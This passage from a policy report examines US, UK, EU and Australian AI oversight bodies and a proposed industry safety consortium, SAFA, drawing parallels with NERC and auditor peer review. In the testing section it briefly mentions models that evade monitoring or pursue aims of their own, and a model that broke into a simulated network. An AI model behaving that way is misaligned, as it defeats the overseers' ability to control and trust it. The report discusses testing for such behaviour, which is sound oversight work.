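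The White House also considered a body run jointly by government and industry, and officials drafted an executive order for it. 李 writes that the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed new AI regulation, while Stan writes that it had too little support inside the administration. Both repeat the same report by The Information, so neither confirms the other. The two explanations are compatible, since objections from two such powerful executives could easily have led the draft's supporters in the White House to drop it.

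Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then turned to SAFA, which would launch without federal oversight. Nobody outside the talks knows whether they still hope for official backing later, as Hassabis did in July. Meanwhile, the White House accord of 29 September contains commitments on controls and audits but creates no body to enforce them. Zuckerberg's and Huang's companies both signed it, so the two men seem to have objected more to a new authority than to outside audits.

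The accord treats "laws or regulations" as a future possibility, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to the president, took it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

Days later the president announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* lists the other leaders as Andrew Ferguson of the FTC and senior officials from the Pentagon and the federal personnel office. None of the four comes from the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI. A few weeks earlier, Ferguson had opposed an antitrust exemption for AI companies.

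The force has until about the start of February 2027, 120 days in all, to make recommendations, and its work includes reviewing how AI companies report breaches, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. If SAFA starts on time, it will be writing its own rules on incident reports in the same weeks. The force could adopt SAFA's draft or make it obsolete.

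Control over CAISI has moved towards the White House too. In October, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, the administration was planning to have three senior CAISI officials report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. AP describes an informal arrangement of this kind in November. Critics fear that officials could soften CAISI's findings to suit the industry, others think closeness to the president might bring it more money and attention, and both could happen.

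### Who would test what

SAFA's planners have not decided whether it should run tests or leave them to CAISI. Government testers can use classified knowledge of how attackers work, and antitrust law doesn't limit what they may ask. But SAFA could raise more money from its members than Congress has given CAISI, pay salaries closer to those at the laboratories, and publish results that the White House might withhold.

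One solution is to divide the work by subject. The June order concerns cyber attacks, so government testers could concentrate on those and on weapons, while SAFA tested whether models evade monitoring or pursue aims of their own. SAFA's testing would fill a gap, because no American agency appears to have a clear duty to test for loss of control. But the Hugging Face attack involved both kinds of danger, and under a rigid division each tester might see only part of the evidence.

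SAFA and CAISI could also work at different stages of a model's development. Under the August framework, firms are asked for models that are nearly ready for launch, so SAFA could organise tests earlier, during training and internal use. This earlier testing would suit embedded evaluators, who already work inside some companies, but it would require much more access than firms usually give a trade body.

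Alternatively, SAFA could write the methods and qualify the testers, and CAISI could run the most sensitive tests. This resembles how NERC writes standards and FERC approves them, except that CAISI can't reject a standard or punish anyone who breaks it.

Without an agreed division, a firm might face two reviews in a row. In the earlier example of a $5 billion launch, each day of delay costs the firm about $13.7 million in sales, so two consecutive 30-day reviews would cost about $822 million, against $411 million if they ran at the same time. Parallel reviews may be impossible if the government's security rules keep SAFA's testers away from the model. The firm would then have a strong reason to drop SAFA's review, which is safer to refuse because SAFA has no equivalent of export controls.

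The results could also conflict. If government testers warn about a model and SAFA's don't, the firm will probably listen to the government. If only SAFA's testers warn about it, the firm can release the model and tell customers that officials have examined it. Logan Koepke of the non-profit Upturn told AP that the mission of government evaluators becomes unclear when officials also encourage companies to hire their own evaluators.

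### Britain, the European Union and Australia

Britain's AI Security Institute has more money and staff than CAISI but no more legal power, and it tests models with developers' permission. Transformer found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their summer models listed several weaknesses that the British institute had found and none that CAISI had found. The institute also has closer links to the rest of its government, and its chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI.

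That position looked less secure by September. Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1, and the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had received it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The US Office of the National Cyber Director then asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American officials had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

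The request was no more binding than the institute's arrangements, but the companies had more to lose by refusing it. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that an American official described the request as the policy for every new frontier model. But the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release earlier that month, so the policy either began later or allows exceptions.

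In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published in October, AISI says it does not seek to mandate requirements, but it hopes the practices it develops with companies might later inform formal standards. This puts it in some competition with SAFA and the Frontier Model Forum, though all three could use the same tests.

The European Union's AI Office has much stronger powers on paper. Under the AI Act, the European Commission, acting through the office, can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model. If these aren't enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model through an API or the source code. It can also order the developer to reduce a serious risk, and can restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the European market.

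These powers are so new that there is little evidence of how they work in practice. They also don't require a developer to get the office's permission before launching a model. To intervene, the office would have to notice the danger, gather evidence and justify an order, which takes specialists whom developers also want to hire. A firm that finds the demands too heavy can keep a model out of Europe, though it would give up one of its largest markets.

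Australia decided unusually quickly to regulate frontier developers. The prime minister disclosed the intrusion into the Medicare statistics portal on 23 September, and his government announced its plan 48 days later. Piper Alderman notes that a parliamentary committee had already recommended each of the plan's six duties in a letter of 12 October. The duties include applying security controls at every stage of development, publishing safety frameworks, and responding when standards change. A new regulator would enforce them, and the Australian AI Safety Institute would provide the technical advice.

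One of the 18 recommendations in a government review of the Medicare incident was to explore "limited use" protections, which would restrict how officials could use a company's voluntary report against it. The government accepted the recommendation but did not mention such protections in its plan. Without these protections, which resemble the immunity American pilots get for reporting mistakes, a company might report only what the law requires. The government also has to decide how large to make the penalties and whether they should apply to directors personally.

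| | CAISI (US) | AI Security Institute (UK) | AI Office (EU) | Planned regulator (Australia) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power to demand a model | None | None | Yes, for models on the EU market | Firms must allow independent evaluation; terms unsettled |
| Power to stop a model | None; the Commerce Department has used export controls | None | The Commission can restrict or withdraw it | Not announced |
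| Penalties | None | None | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | "Significant"; amounts unsettled |
| Access in practice | Agreements with five developers | Pre-release tests by agreement, uncertain since September 2026 | Powers in force since August 2026 | None yet |

The two offices in this table with no legal power to compel anyone have tested the most unreleased models, probably because companies trust them with secrets and expect useful advice in return. A regulator that can fine a company may get more documents from it but fewer frank conversations. Australia's split between a regulator and a technical institute might preserve some of that trust, as long as the institute doesn't pass everything it learns to the regulator.

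### One firm under several authorities

Large developers already work with several of these bodies at once. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reports that Microsoft belongs to the Frontier Model Forum and has agreed to test its models with both CAISI and the British institute. The firm whose model broke into a simulated network might have to explain that result in Brussels, Canberra and California, and show it to officials in Washington.

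A private body could save this firm a lot of work. If SAFA's test method and report format satisfied all four governments, the firm could run the test once and submit the same report to each. It could also report incidents on a single form that contained what each regulator requires. SAFA would gain influence without any new legal power, because a firm that departed from its methods would have to prepare separate evidence for each government.

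Regulators would still have to accept the report. Under the AI Act, a developer that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to meet the duties the standard covers. Only recognised European standards organisations can write these standards, so SAFA would first have to persuade them to adopt its test. Australia might be easier to influence, since its government has not yet decided what an independent evaluation involves.

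The firm could also use one body to avoid another. It could show the AI Office a favourable SAFA audit and argue that a further evaluation would repeat the work. It could cite the White House's wishes when refusing the British institute access, whether or not it had wanted to grant access. If SAFA's auditor were stricter than the government's reviewers, the firm could leave SAFA and rely on the government's review.

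SAFA can limit this behaviour by publishing the scope of every audit, so that regulators can see what the auditor did not examine. It could also agree with CAISI and the British institute that each will tell the others when a firm refuses access, although the firm's confidentiality terms might forbid that. Neither step would help against an instruction from the White House, because an American consortium is unlikely to defy a government that can put export controls on its members' products.

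### Does self-regulation keep the law away?

Stan reports that Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation is not enough for AI, and that former Meta executive Nick Clegg also criticised self-policing by the laboratories. Such critics often worry that a body like SAFA would let legislators believe someone has dealt with the problem.

The two older industries give this worry some support. Utilities founded NERC while federal officials were asking for power over the grid, and Congress didn't pass a law for compulsory standards until 37 years later. Accountants introduced peer review under pressure from Congress, and a federal regulator for auditors arrived 25 years later. Nobody can say how much of the delay the private bodies caused, because lobbying, a general dislike of regulation and other things also blocked the early bills. But opponents of a law could cite these bodies as a reason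 not to pass one.

The same two bodies also wrote many of the rules that later became legally binding. FERC approved most of the standards that NERC submitted. Congress created the PCAOB because it no longer trusted the accountants, yet the new board adopted the AICPA's auditing standards as its interim rules in April 2003, and some stayed in force for more than 20 years. Writing hundreds of pages of auditing rules from scratch would have taken the board years.

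Self-regulation can therefore delay a law and later make it easier to write. The delay does the most damage when the private body hides failures, as happened when every large firm got a good report from peer review. By contrast, investigators could use NERC's rules to show exactly what FirstEnergy had done wrong. Years before the blackout, NERC had admitted that voluntary compliance was no longer enough and asked Congress to make compliance mandatory.

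SAFA's founders have partly followed NERC's example. They first sought federal oversight, and OpenAI has proposed a federal law with compulsory assessments. It is less clear how they will act once SAFA exists and a bill threatens a specific launch. They might use SAFA as the accountants used peer review in 1978, by telling Congress that it makes the FRONTIER Act's compulsory verification unnecessary. They could instead give Congress SAFA's record of which firms broke which standards, which would provide legislators with better evidence for a law than they had for Sarbanes-Oxley.

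A delay would probably do more harm in AI than it did in electricity. The grid changed slowly between 1968 and 2003, and NERC's older rules were still useful when Congress adopted them. AI developers release new models every few months, so a standard that SAFA wrote in 2027 could be obsolete long before a legislature took it up. Australia's government announced its six duties first and left the technical standards until later, so SAFA could influence those standards if it can produce usable drafts before Australian officials write their own.
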